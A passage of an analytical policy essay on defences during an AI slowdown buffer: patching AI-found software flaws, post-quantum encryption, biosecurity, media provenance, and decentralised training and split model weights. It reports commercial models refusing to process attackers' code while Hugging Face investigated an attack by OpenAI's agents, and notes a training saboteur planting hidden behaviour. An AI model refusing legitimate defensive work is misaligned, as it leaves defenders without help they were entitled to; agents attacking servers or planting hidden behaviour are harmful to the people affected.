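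If AISLE is right, attackers can already find many of these flaws, so defenders have less of a head start in finding them than Anthropic suggests. But defenders without access to Glasswing can also start looking with the models they have. The strong model matters more for judging which flaws are dangerous, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real without a human having to check.

### From a reported flaw to an installed patch

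Repairs have gone much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and nearly everyone uses. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the count for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
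| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers released about 100 patches a month between those dates, while Anthropic sent them about 650 new reports a month. Even if the reports stopped, clearing the backlog at that rate would take about 45 months. That estimate is somewhat high, since some reports are false alarms or duplicates and Anthropic doesn't notice every repair. But if half the backlog needed no action, the rest would still take nearly two years.

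The models had also produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. The security company traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in the year, and found that attackers had exploited only two. It counted 217 repairs, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck had counted only entries marked "fixed", whereas Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. He adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products,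 and that VulnCheck sells competing data on flaws.

Defenders may have found and repaired other flaws before attackers could use them, so the fact that only two were exploited doesn't show that the danger was exaggerated.

VulnCheck's argument about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, and his colleagues spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found one minor flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl published, it rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor, with nine still undecided. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings, so volunteers can't rely on Claude's ratings to decide which reports to read first.

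Checking more findings and reporting fewer seems to work better. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's small service also checks each finding before reporting it. According to the service, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The projects it worked with may have been easier to work with, but 80% is far higher than Anthropic's 12%.

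#### Installing the patch

A released patch can even help attackers until people install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. A model that is good at writing exploits shortens that work. CyberScoop reported that, in Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to fully patch a flaw had risen from 32 days to 43. The organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. Verizon's data end in October 2025, according to CPO Magazine, so they show how far behind organisations were before Mythos.

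Attackers have become faster. The average time from the release of a patch to the first attack on the flaw was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest figure at an estimated minus seven days. A negative average means that attacks often begin before any patch exists, and installing patches faster can't prevent those attacks. Defenders have to find the flaw first or limit what an intruder can do once inside. For this reason, Anthropic recommends older precautions that any organisation can take now without a frontier model, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, turning off unneeded features and keeping complete logs.

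#### Who pays for repairs

AI companies have mostly contributed access to their own models. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and later participants. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source software, described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), this fund also consists of credits, and customers of Anthropic's scanning service see the model's findings but cannot use the model directly. Restricting access in this way lets many more organisations benefit without giving attackers a general hacking tool.

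Credits pay for computing, which helps most with finding flaws and drafting patches, but not for a volunteer's time to read a report, test a repair and answer users whose software it breaks. Anthropic has begun working with Alpha-Omega, a project that supports maintainers, but judging by the figures, salaries for maintainers would probably now do more good than another search for flaws. The contrast with businesses supports this. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a public model, largely because they were repairing their own code and had staff to do it.

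### Replacing the internet's encryption

On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that advances in AI posed new threats to encryption. Chan (2026), in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, reported that current models were not an immediate danger, but that adversaries were collecting encrypted data to read later. Sabin and Olson (2026), in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*, described the warning as urgent. The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which supports moving to new standards "as soon as possible".

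Two computers that have never communicated before can agree on a secret key because ordinary computers take far too long to solve certain mathematical problems, such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors. A large quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on different problems, which nobody knows how to solve quickly even with a quantum computer.

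Most of the preparation came before the December warning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began choosing new algorithms in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, so organisations already had algorithms to move to. In June, a presidential order put the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director in charge of the federal transition, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) then gave agencies 120 days to submit plans and until the end of 2030 to remove as much of the risk as feasible. The earlier target was 2035, according to CyberScoop.

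The four-and-a-half-year transition involves more than updating software. Organisations first have to find every place where they use the old algorithms, including in door locks, medical devices and programs whose authors left years ago. ExecutiveGov reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and a G7 working group advise them to list those uses, work out which systems depend on one another and make the change as they replace old equipment. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, the June order, calls for faster approval of encryption products, because agencies can't buy products that are still awaiting certification. Each agency and company mostly pays for its own systems, though the order aims to save money through shared purchasing and training.

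Replacing the old encryption doesn't require a frontier model, so a pause that switched off most AI would barely delay it. But the replacement can't protect data that adversaries have already copied. If a ministry sends a file that must stay secret for ten years at the end of 2030, just before it changes over, it is relying on nobody breaking the old encryption before 2041.

New code also brings new mistakes. Anthropic's list of repaired flaws includes one in how a widely used encryption library implemented ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. The mathematics was sound, but the program could write past the end of a block of memory. Defenders therefore have to check new encryption code as carefully as the code it replaces. They should also make algorithms easy to swap, since a later result, perhaps from an AI, could weaken one of the new algorithms.

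### Slowing an epidemic

Biological defence involves far more physical equipment. Buterin imagines how it might work in an epidemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught two outbreaks at the start. When a third gets through, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise the virus, and hospitals expect instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. Filtered air has already slowed the spread. About 60% of people wear masks when a tester warns them and stay at home when they are infected, and the epidemic dies out in two months.

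#### Cleaner air

Filters catch particles that carry viruses, while germicidal ultraviolet light damages the viruses' genetic material. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers aim them at the air above people's heads. Newer far-ultraviolet lamps could shine on a whole room because their shorter wavelength barely penetrates skin, though researchers are still studying long-term exposure and the ozone the lamps produce.

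In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is roughly proportional to the rate at which infected people breathe it out, divided by the rate at which ventilation and filters remove it. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding a filter equivalent to four more air changes an hour triples the removal rate, so the amount of virus falls to a third of its previous level.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each infected person would otherwise infect 2.4 others, and that the risk of infection is proportional to the amount of virus inhaled. If every infection happened in a room with such a filter, the number would fall to 0.8 and the epidemic would shrink. If only half did, it would fall to 2.4 × (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.6, and the epidemic would keep growing. To stop the growth, masks and isolation would have to prevent about 40% of the remaining infections, which is roughly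 how Buterin's imaginary city succeeds. Filters help less when people talk face to face, and don't help against diseases that spread through food or touch.

A school can plug in a portable filter the day it arrives, but refitting most of a country's buildings takes many years. Building owners pay for the equipment, but much of the benefit goes to people the occupants would have infected elsewhere, so owners will buy too little unless governments subsidise clean air or require it in building codes. A city could begin with hospitals, schools and public transport.

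#### Early warning, DNA screening and vaccines

Wastewater monitoring detects genetic material from pathogens shed by people who may not know they are ill. A laboratory that tests only for listed viruses will miss a new one. Sequencing everything in a sample can reveal something unfamiliar, but it costs more and the data is harder to interpret, though AI could help with that. Governments usually pay for monitoring because no single household has much reason to.

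DNA synthesis screening works earlier, while an attacker is still trying to obtain a pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Willing companies can start doing this within months. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, or a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Attackers might also split an order between suppliers or use AI to design a sequence that screening doesn't recognise. Governments can close some of these gaps by making screening compulsory. Toner cites the rules that accompanied President Biden's order on AI as a model.

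Vaccines can't prevent the first infections with a new virus, but they can end an epidemic sooner. Scientists published the Covid virus's genome in January 2020, and the first regulators authorised vaccines that December. Trials and manufacturing took most of those 11 months and design took very little, so a better AI model would save less time than having factories and trial networks ready to start. Governments would have to pay to keep those factories idle between epidemics. Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses, though she offers her list only as a sketch because biosecurity isn't her field.

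### Helping people judge what they see

Information defences either show where something came from or help people judge whether it is true. Under a provenance system, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a photograph. Anyone can check the signature, which no longer matches if the picture has been changed. This works better than trying to recognise fakes, which gets harder as AI improves. But a missing signature doesn't show that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures don't have one and websites often remove the record when someone uploads a file. Camera makers, software companies and platforms would need to pay for the scheme and adopt it together, which probably takes years. A news organisation could still begin by signing its own pictures.

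Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets users add context to misleading posts. X doesn't simply count votes, because a large political group could then approve whatever it liked. In simplified form, its algorithm predicts each user's rating of a note as:

μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

μ is the average rating, and i(user) is how generously the user tends to rate notes. The last term measures how well the note's political slant matches the user's. i(note) is the part of the note's score that the other terms don't explain, and X displays a note only if this part is high enough. Praise from one political side mostly raises the last term, so a note generally needs support from people who usually disagree.

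Buterin thinks Community Notes still does some good, though he gives no measurements. Its effect depends heavily on timing. If a false post gets 80% of its views before a note appears, and the note halves the remaining views, it prevents only 10% of the total. Faster notes could therefore help more than better-written ones. AI could draft the notes, as long as people still rated them.

Buterin also reports that governments and social networks have begun using zero-knowledge proofs to check identity. These let someone prove a fact about themselves, such as citizenship, without revealing who they are. A platform could use them to stop one person from running thousands of accounts, but they wouldn't stop a real person from lying.

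### Which defences fit in the buffer

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models similar to Mythos within six to 12 months. If one of them immediately released its model openly, the buffer would last about eight to 14 months from the launch of Glasswing in April. By early November, between half and nearly nine-tenths of that time had passed, and maintainers had patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

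The table compares a 12-month buffer with a 24-month one, assuming defenders start immediately. The entries on biology and information are rough judgements.

| Defence | Time needed | Done in 12 months? | Done in 24 months? | Needs frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies repair their own software | Weeks to months | Mostly | Yes | Helps a lot |
| Organisations install released patches | Median of 43 days, much longer for some | Partly | Mostly, if they change their habits | No |
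| Maintainers clear the open-source backlog | About 45 months at the recent rate | No | Only with far more labour | Helps with drafts and checks |
| US agencies replace old encryption | About 4.5 years | No | Only the most sensitive systems | No |
| DNA suppliers screen orders | Months for willing companies | Partly | Mostly, if the law covers the rest | No |
| Owners clean indoor air | Days for a room, many years for a country | Some hospitals and schools | More high-risk buildings | No |
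| Governments prepare vaccine factories and trials | Years | No | Partly | Helps with design |
| Cameras and platforms adopt signed media | Years | Some news organisations | Partly | No |

Doubling N helps least where too few people are doing the work. At the recent rate, another year would bring about 1,200 open-source patches and nearly 7,800 new reports. To clear the backlog within 12 months and keep up with new reports, maintainers would have to release about 1,000 patches a month, ten times as many as now. Using AI to write and test patches could close part of that gap, as could discarding weak reports before maintainers see them, but the work would also take more people. A government that arranged a year's delay without hiring more people to do this work would waste much of the year.

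Work on slow defences such as encryption and clean air needs to start long before the dangerous model exists. Better forecasting, Toner's second way of lengthening the buffer, is most valuable here. A forecast that gives two years' warning is as useful to someone building air filters as a two-year delay, and far easier to arrange. It is less useful to someone who needs the new model to find the flaws, as the earlier worked model of delay showed.

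### Where attackers keep the advantage

Some critics doubt that any amount of time or money would be enough, because attackers have the advantage in certain fields. The offence-defence balance compares the cost of carrying out an attack with the cost of preventing it. If an attacker can spend $1,000 on an attack that costs $1 million to block, a richer defender can still lose. New technology can also shift the balance towards attackers even as defenders spend more.

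Encryption is the best case for defenders. Adding one bit to a well-designed secret key doubles the work of someone who tries every possibility, and adds almost no work for the owner. But this advantage lasts only as long as nobody finds a shortcut, and mathematicians haven't proved that none exists. The NSA's warning shows how quickly a field that favours defenders could change.

The outlook for software is less certain. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so defenders have to deal with all of them. But a program contains a limited number of flaws, and one good patch can protect every copy. Curl offers some support for this view, since developers had already examined its code exceptionally carefully and Mythos found only one minor flaw there in May. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage once companies use models like Mythos to check programs before release. That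 is plausible for new software from careful companies, but much less so for a water company's old control system, whose manufacturer may no longer exist and which operators are afraid to switch off for an update.

Attackers also have an advantage with information, because AI can produce a false story with less effort than people need to check it. Provenance helps honest sources prove what is theirs, so the work it requires doesn't grow with the number of fakes. But it offers little protection against a persuasive argument from a source people already trust.

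Biology is the hardest field to defend. An attacker can choose one pathogen and one moment, and the disease then spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to protect whole populations for years. The best response is to favour defences that don't depend on predicting the pathogen, such as filters, masks and broad sequencing. An attacker can't easily design a virus that passes through a good filter. But these defences also take the longest to install, and a single failure could kill millions of people. Toner admits that adaptation may not prevent a catastrophe if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together. Developers therefore have good reason to withhold dangerous biological capabilities for longer than hacking skills, because deaths are irreversible, whereas hospitals can restore their computers from a backup.

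## Building distributed AI that no single company controls

A company that withholds a dangerous model also decides who may use it for defence. Hugging Face faced a similar problem in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked its servers. Its staff first tried to investigate with commercial frontier models, but these refused to process the attackers' commands and code, according to Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*. The staff then completed the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. Without an open model, they might have needed another company's permission to investigate the attack. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, uses the incident to argue for open models, but one incident doesn't show how often such refusals matter.

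People can distribute some parts of AI without the others. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI into compute, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model). If a developer publishes the weights but keeps its data and training code, users can run and modify the model but can't rebuild it. They depend on that developer, or on someone else with a large cluster of chips, for the next generation of models.

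### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are further along than any other kind of distributed AI. The best ones are Chinese. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is one of them, they are roughly six months behind the best closed models on general release, judging by the earlier comparison with American models. The lag is longer if Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't one of them, or if the comparison includes models that the public can't use, such as Mythos Preview in April.

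The lag varies a lot between tasks and developers. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect, a start-up that sells compute and training tools, had 18 models try to speed up the training of a small language model. The models had to improve the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and were scored on how much of the gap to the human record they closed. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82% and its Opus 5 closed 54%. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, closed 52%, but GLM 5.2 closed 20% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12%. These are each model's best results, and they partly reflect time spent, since Fable 5 worked for nearly nine days and Kimi K3 for three and a half. Still, someone who had to use GLM or DeepSeek because Kimi was unavailable would be much further behind on this task.

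### Models on users' own machines

Whether people can run a model themselves depends mainly on memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 35 billion parameters takes up 17.5 GB, which fits in the memory of an expensive laptop's graphics chip. Buterin runs a Qwen3.5 model of this size on a laptop with an Nvidia 5090 chip. According to LeoDex's *Vitalik Buterin Builds Self-Sovereign AI Setup, Calls for Ethereum-Specific Models*, the model produces up to 90 tokens (word fragments) a second, which is much faster than anyone reads. He also keeps a copy of Wikipedia on the laptop, so fewer of his searches reach anyone else.

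When someone runs an AI model on their own laptop, no company can read their questions, refuse to answer them or switch the model off. But a model with 500 billion parameters needs 250 GB of memory even when each parameter is stored in 4 bits, so people who rely on laptops have to use models weaker than the best open-weight and closed ones. A hospital or city government could run the larger models on its own servers, which would give it the same independence at a higher price.

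### Training one model at many sites

Downloading a model gives people no say in how the next one is trained. To have a say, those without a giant data centre would have to combine their chips over the internet, and slow connections are the main obstacle.

In ordinary training, chips process different pieces of data and combine their results after every step. This works well inside a data centre. But a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 140 GB, and sending that much data at 1 gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. If each training step takes ten seconds, the chips are idle 99% of the time.

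Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the waiting by letting each site work alone for long stretches. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps. These are called inner steps.
3. Each site compares its new weights with the old ones to find the total change.
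4. The sites exchange their changes and average them.
5. Every site applies the average change to the original copy. This outer step usually also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. All the sites now have the same model again, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00. Training at site A lowers it to 0.90, and training at site B lowers it to 0.80. The average drop is 0.15, so both sites start the next round at 0.85 if they carry nothing over from earlier rounds. In Douillard and colleagues' experiment, eight workers matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

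In the 70-billion-parameter example, 500 steps take 5,000 seconds, so an exchange of 1,120 seconds adds about 22% to the training time. If the sites round each change to 4 bits, they send a quarter as much data, and the exchange adds only about 6%. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) removes much of the remaining wait by sending different parts of the model at different times while training continues.

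SparseLoCo, a later method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), sends only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model over the internet. Each site sent the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position in the block. The site added nearly all of what it hadn't sent to the next round's changes, so a small change that kept recurring eventually became large enough to send.

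The table applies these methods to the same example. The last column uses 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

| Method | Data sent each time | Time added at 1 gigabit per second | Time added at 60 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every step at 16 bits | 140 GB | 112 times the training time | About 1,870 times the training time |
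| Exchange every 500 steps at 16 bits | 140 GB | 22% | 373% |
| Exchange every 500 steps at 4 bits | 35 GB | 6% | 93% |
| Exchange every 500 steps with SparseLoCo | About 2 GB | 0.3% | 5% |

These figures count only sending. Receiving takes extra time, especially with SparseLoCo, because each site downloads every other site's changes separately.

Splitting training across sites also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight worsens the model as much as cutting training compute by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. A few large participants therefore train more efficiently than thousands of small ones, which works against the aim of spreading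 control.

Another obstacle for home users is that every DiLoCo site has to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research, another start-up, instead gives each machine only part of the model, and each machine passes its intermediate results to the next. It has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way with a network of volunteers.

### The largest decentralised runs

Covenant-72B is the largest model yet trained collaboratively over the internet, according to its developers. The table compares it with two earlier decentralised models and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023. The compute figures use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%.

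| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Who could take part | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |
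| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Meta only | 65.6% |

Consilience did no better than guessing, though that score comes from its first run, and Nous Research was still training it. Covenant-72B used a little over half as much compute as Llama 2 and roughly matched it across seven tests. This is progress for decentralised training, but Llama 2 was nearly three years old by then.

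Communication between sites is no longer the main problem. Sites training INTELLECT-1 spent 8.3 minutes exchanging data for every 38 minutes of work. Covenant's sites, training a model seven times as large, spent 70 seconds for every 20 minutes.

Covenant also had to check the work of strangers, since participants could join and leave freely and earned rewards for useful work. A program called Gauntlet tested whether a participant's changes reduced the model's errors on small samples of text. To catch people who copied others, it compared the improvement on their assigned data with the improvement on other data. It also scaled down unusually large changes so that no one could dominate the average. About 24 participants submitted changes in a typical round, and Gauntlet accepted about 17. But because these tests measure usefulness, they might miss a saboteur whose changes improved the model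 on ordinary text and also taught it a hidden behaviour.

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, is easier to distribute. Most of the work is attempting problems, which a machine can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way. It then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally, which suggests that even a company committed to decentralised training finds a single cluster more practical for some work.

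#### How far they trail the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which finished after that estimate, still used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most of any run Epoch AI knew of, though some companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

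Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower, though. Prime Intellect reported INTELLECT-1 in December 2024, and Covenant AI reported a run eight times as large 15 months later. That is about 5-fold a year, the same as for frontier runs, and at that rate the gap wouldn't close. Two runs aren't much evidence, but a slowdown is plausible because the earlier growth started from very small models, when a 20-fold increase took little compute.

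Epoch AI also looked at how much computing power other decentralised projects have assembled. At its peak, Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, could have done a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI would pay for a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations. Bitcoin miners earn money and Folding@home's volunteers don't, so a decentralised project will probably have to pay people to get near the frontier. Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but doubts they will reach the frontier this decade.

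### Public and donated computing power

Governments could instead buy a large cluster and let the public use it. In September 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 15 trillion tokens using a national supercomputer. By the same estimate as before, this took about 13 times as much compute as Covenant-72B and about 1/80 as much as Grok 4.

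*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their existing and planned computers, but would probably have to invest much more to keep up. If the compute used in the largest frontier runs grows fivefold a year, a pool that matches the largest run today would have a fifth of the compute it needs after one year and a twenty-fifth after two.

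Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after Europe's shared physics laboratory. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes it as a single civilian project, possibly at several sites, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources. This would take frontier AI out of any one company's control, but somebody would still have to run the project and decide who could use its models. Having several sites under one management wouldn't spread control the way Buterin wants.

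Donors can also provide chips. Marin, an open research project, is training a model with 535 billion parameters and publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. Its developers publicly predicted the model's score on a standard test before the initial training had finished. The model uses only 23 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, 200 times less than Grok 4. Anyone can inspect the work, but a run of this size depended on donated chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that they came from the foundation of Lori Huang and her husband Jensen, chief executive of Nvidia, the main chip supplier.

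### Checking a computation done by strangers

Someone who uses a model on another person's machine has to trust that it is the right model. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that safety testing has the same problem. A company may publish its results and invite auditors, but outsiders can't confirm that the auditors tested the model that customers use. Tang compares this with operating systems, where each component can have a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

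A hash solves the problem for people who download open weights, since they can check that their file matches the one the auditors tested. It doesn't help customers of a remote service, who never see the file. They have three main options:

- **Repeat some of the work.** Suppose a service secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers. A checker who reruns 300 random answers has a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution (1 − 0.99^300). The checker needs the weights, and has to allow for small rounding differences between chips.
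- **Trust the chip.** Some processors can sign a statement of which program they are running. This is fast, but customers have to trust the chip maker and hope that nobody has extracted the signing key.
- **Ask for a mathematical proof.** The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier can also show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing its weights. Customers then don't have to trust the service or the chip maker, but producing a proof has usually taken far more computing than producing the answer.

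For now, repeating the work is the most practical option for open models, and trusted chips are the most practical for closed ones. These methods can show that a model is the one it is supposed to be, but not that it is safe.

### Buterin's transparent sandbox

Buterin has suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions, making it harder for one organisation to control the complete set, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Open weights, by contrast, prevent a monopoly by giving everyone the whole model.

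Buterin's suggestion is part of his answer to Scott Alexander's Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he objects to relying on a few well-meaning companies that build the most powerful AI first. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), his wider alternative combines public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Public access is easiest to combine with splitting models if developers release the weaker models openly and split only those too dangerous to release.

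EconoTimes doesn't explain how the split would work. The simplest version would resemble Pluralis's training method. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, so three countries could each hold a third of the layers. The first country would send its intermediate results to the second, which would process them further and send the results to the third. A thief who broke into one site, or a government that seized it, would get only a third of the model. No country could secretly run the model for its army or retrain it alone.

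The countries wouldn't need high-bandwidth connections, because with a model of Covenant-72B's dimensions, each site would pass on only about 16 kilobytes per token. But distance would slow the model down, since it can't start on a new token until it has finished the last one. If a signal took 50 milliseconds to travel between sites, each token would take 150 milliseconds to complete the loop, and a single conversation could produce fewer than seven tokens a second. An agent that wrote 10,000 tokens would spend 25 minutes waiting for the network, while Buterin's laptop could produce the same number in under two minutes. The sites could handle many conversations at once, and engineers could reduce the delay by having a small model guess several tokens ahead. People who want to slow AI down might consider the delay an advantage.

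A split protects a model only if nobody already has a complete copy. If one company trained the model and then divided it, the other holders would have to trust that it had deleted the original, which is very hard to prove. They could avoid this by splitting the model during training, as Pluralis does, but nobody has done that at anything like frontier scale. The two countries that held most of the layers might also be able to train replacements for the missing third, probably for much less than a whole new model would cost. Anyone with enough access to the model could also distil it.

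The holders would also need rules, which EconoTimes doesn't specify. If all three countries had to take part, any one could shut off a service that hospitals in the other two relied on. If two were enough, they could act together against the third. The rules would also have to cover who could use the model, who could retrain it, and what would happen if a country left.

It also isn't clear who could see what data. *If you can't trust then verify* describes one possible answer, a Glass Perimeter for a building that two parties who distrust each other need to monitor. All data enters and leaves on optical fibre, and a piece of glass with no electronics splits the light so that both parties receive the same signal. Each can check it on its own computers. This would suit a sandbox that governments used for alignment research, but hospitals and companies probably wouldn't want two governments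 to receive all their questions.

The transparent sandbox is therefore promising but at an early stage. It could make a model harder for a single holder to steal or misuse, but Buterin's larger aim of shared control depends more on the rules than on where the weights are. A pilot with a harmless open model would be cheap and would show whether three governments could agree on such rules before anything important depended on them.

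### Competing without frontier budgets

Developers with less compute can partly compensate by using it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But richer companies can copy a published method and apply it to more chips. Efficiency therefore helps smaller developers stay close behind, but it is unlikely to put them ahead for long.

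For many purposes, open-weight models don't have to be the most advanced. Hugging Face needed a model that was good enough and would do the work, and GLM 5.2 met both requirements. A school or a small business can probably also manage with what models could do last spring. A six-month lag matters more when an attacker has the newest model, because a defender limited to open weights could go half a year without a model that is as good at writing exploits.

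It is more doubtful whether these alternatives are independent. Hugging Face used a Chinese company's model to investigate the attack, and Buterin's laptop runs another. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 on a third, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and this autumn it used more than 2,000 agents running on GLM-5.3 to rewrite its coding agent (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026, *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*). The developers of these models can't take back the weights they have published. But if they stopped publishing new ones, everyone who relied on them would fall further and further behind the frontier until somebody else paid to train a replacement. Some Chinese developers also distil American models, so the open models may partly depend on the closed companies they are supposed to replace.

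Ownership of AI chips is much more widely spread than their manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total. But the design tools and factories for advanced chips belong to a handful of companies. In Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (2026), a reading group objects that Buterin's ideas come from software, where a copy costs nothing, and don't transfer well to physical things. Covenant-72B illustrates the problem, because anyone could take part without permission, but participants were expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At least 70 participants contributed during the whole run, and they all exchanged their changes through the storage service of one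 company, Cloudflare.

These dependencies are less serious than relying on a closed model. Nvidia can't normally switch off a chip it has sold, and Covenant could move to another storage service. OpenAI or Anthropic, however, can cut off a customer the same day. But the companies that make chips and release weights can still decide who gets the next generation. Governments that want AI to stay distributed could reduce that power by paying for open training runs in several countries, with published data and code, so that losing one developer wouldn't end the supply of open models.

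A slowdown that didn't apply to decentralised projects would give them a chance to catch up. If the largest frontier runs stopped growing for two years while decentralised runs kept growing 5-fold a year, the gap in compute would shrink from about 1,000-fold to 40-fold. If decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year, the gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, and people outside the agreement would be close to building the models it was meant to delay.

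## Where distributed AI makes a slowdown harder to enforce

A government could avoid that result by making decentralised projects slow down too, but it would have to find them first. Finding frontier training is easy today. Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because satellite images show the building and grid records show its power use. One company, TSMC, also makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing.

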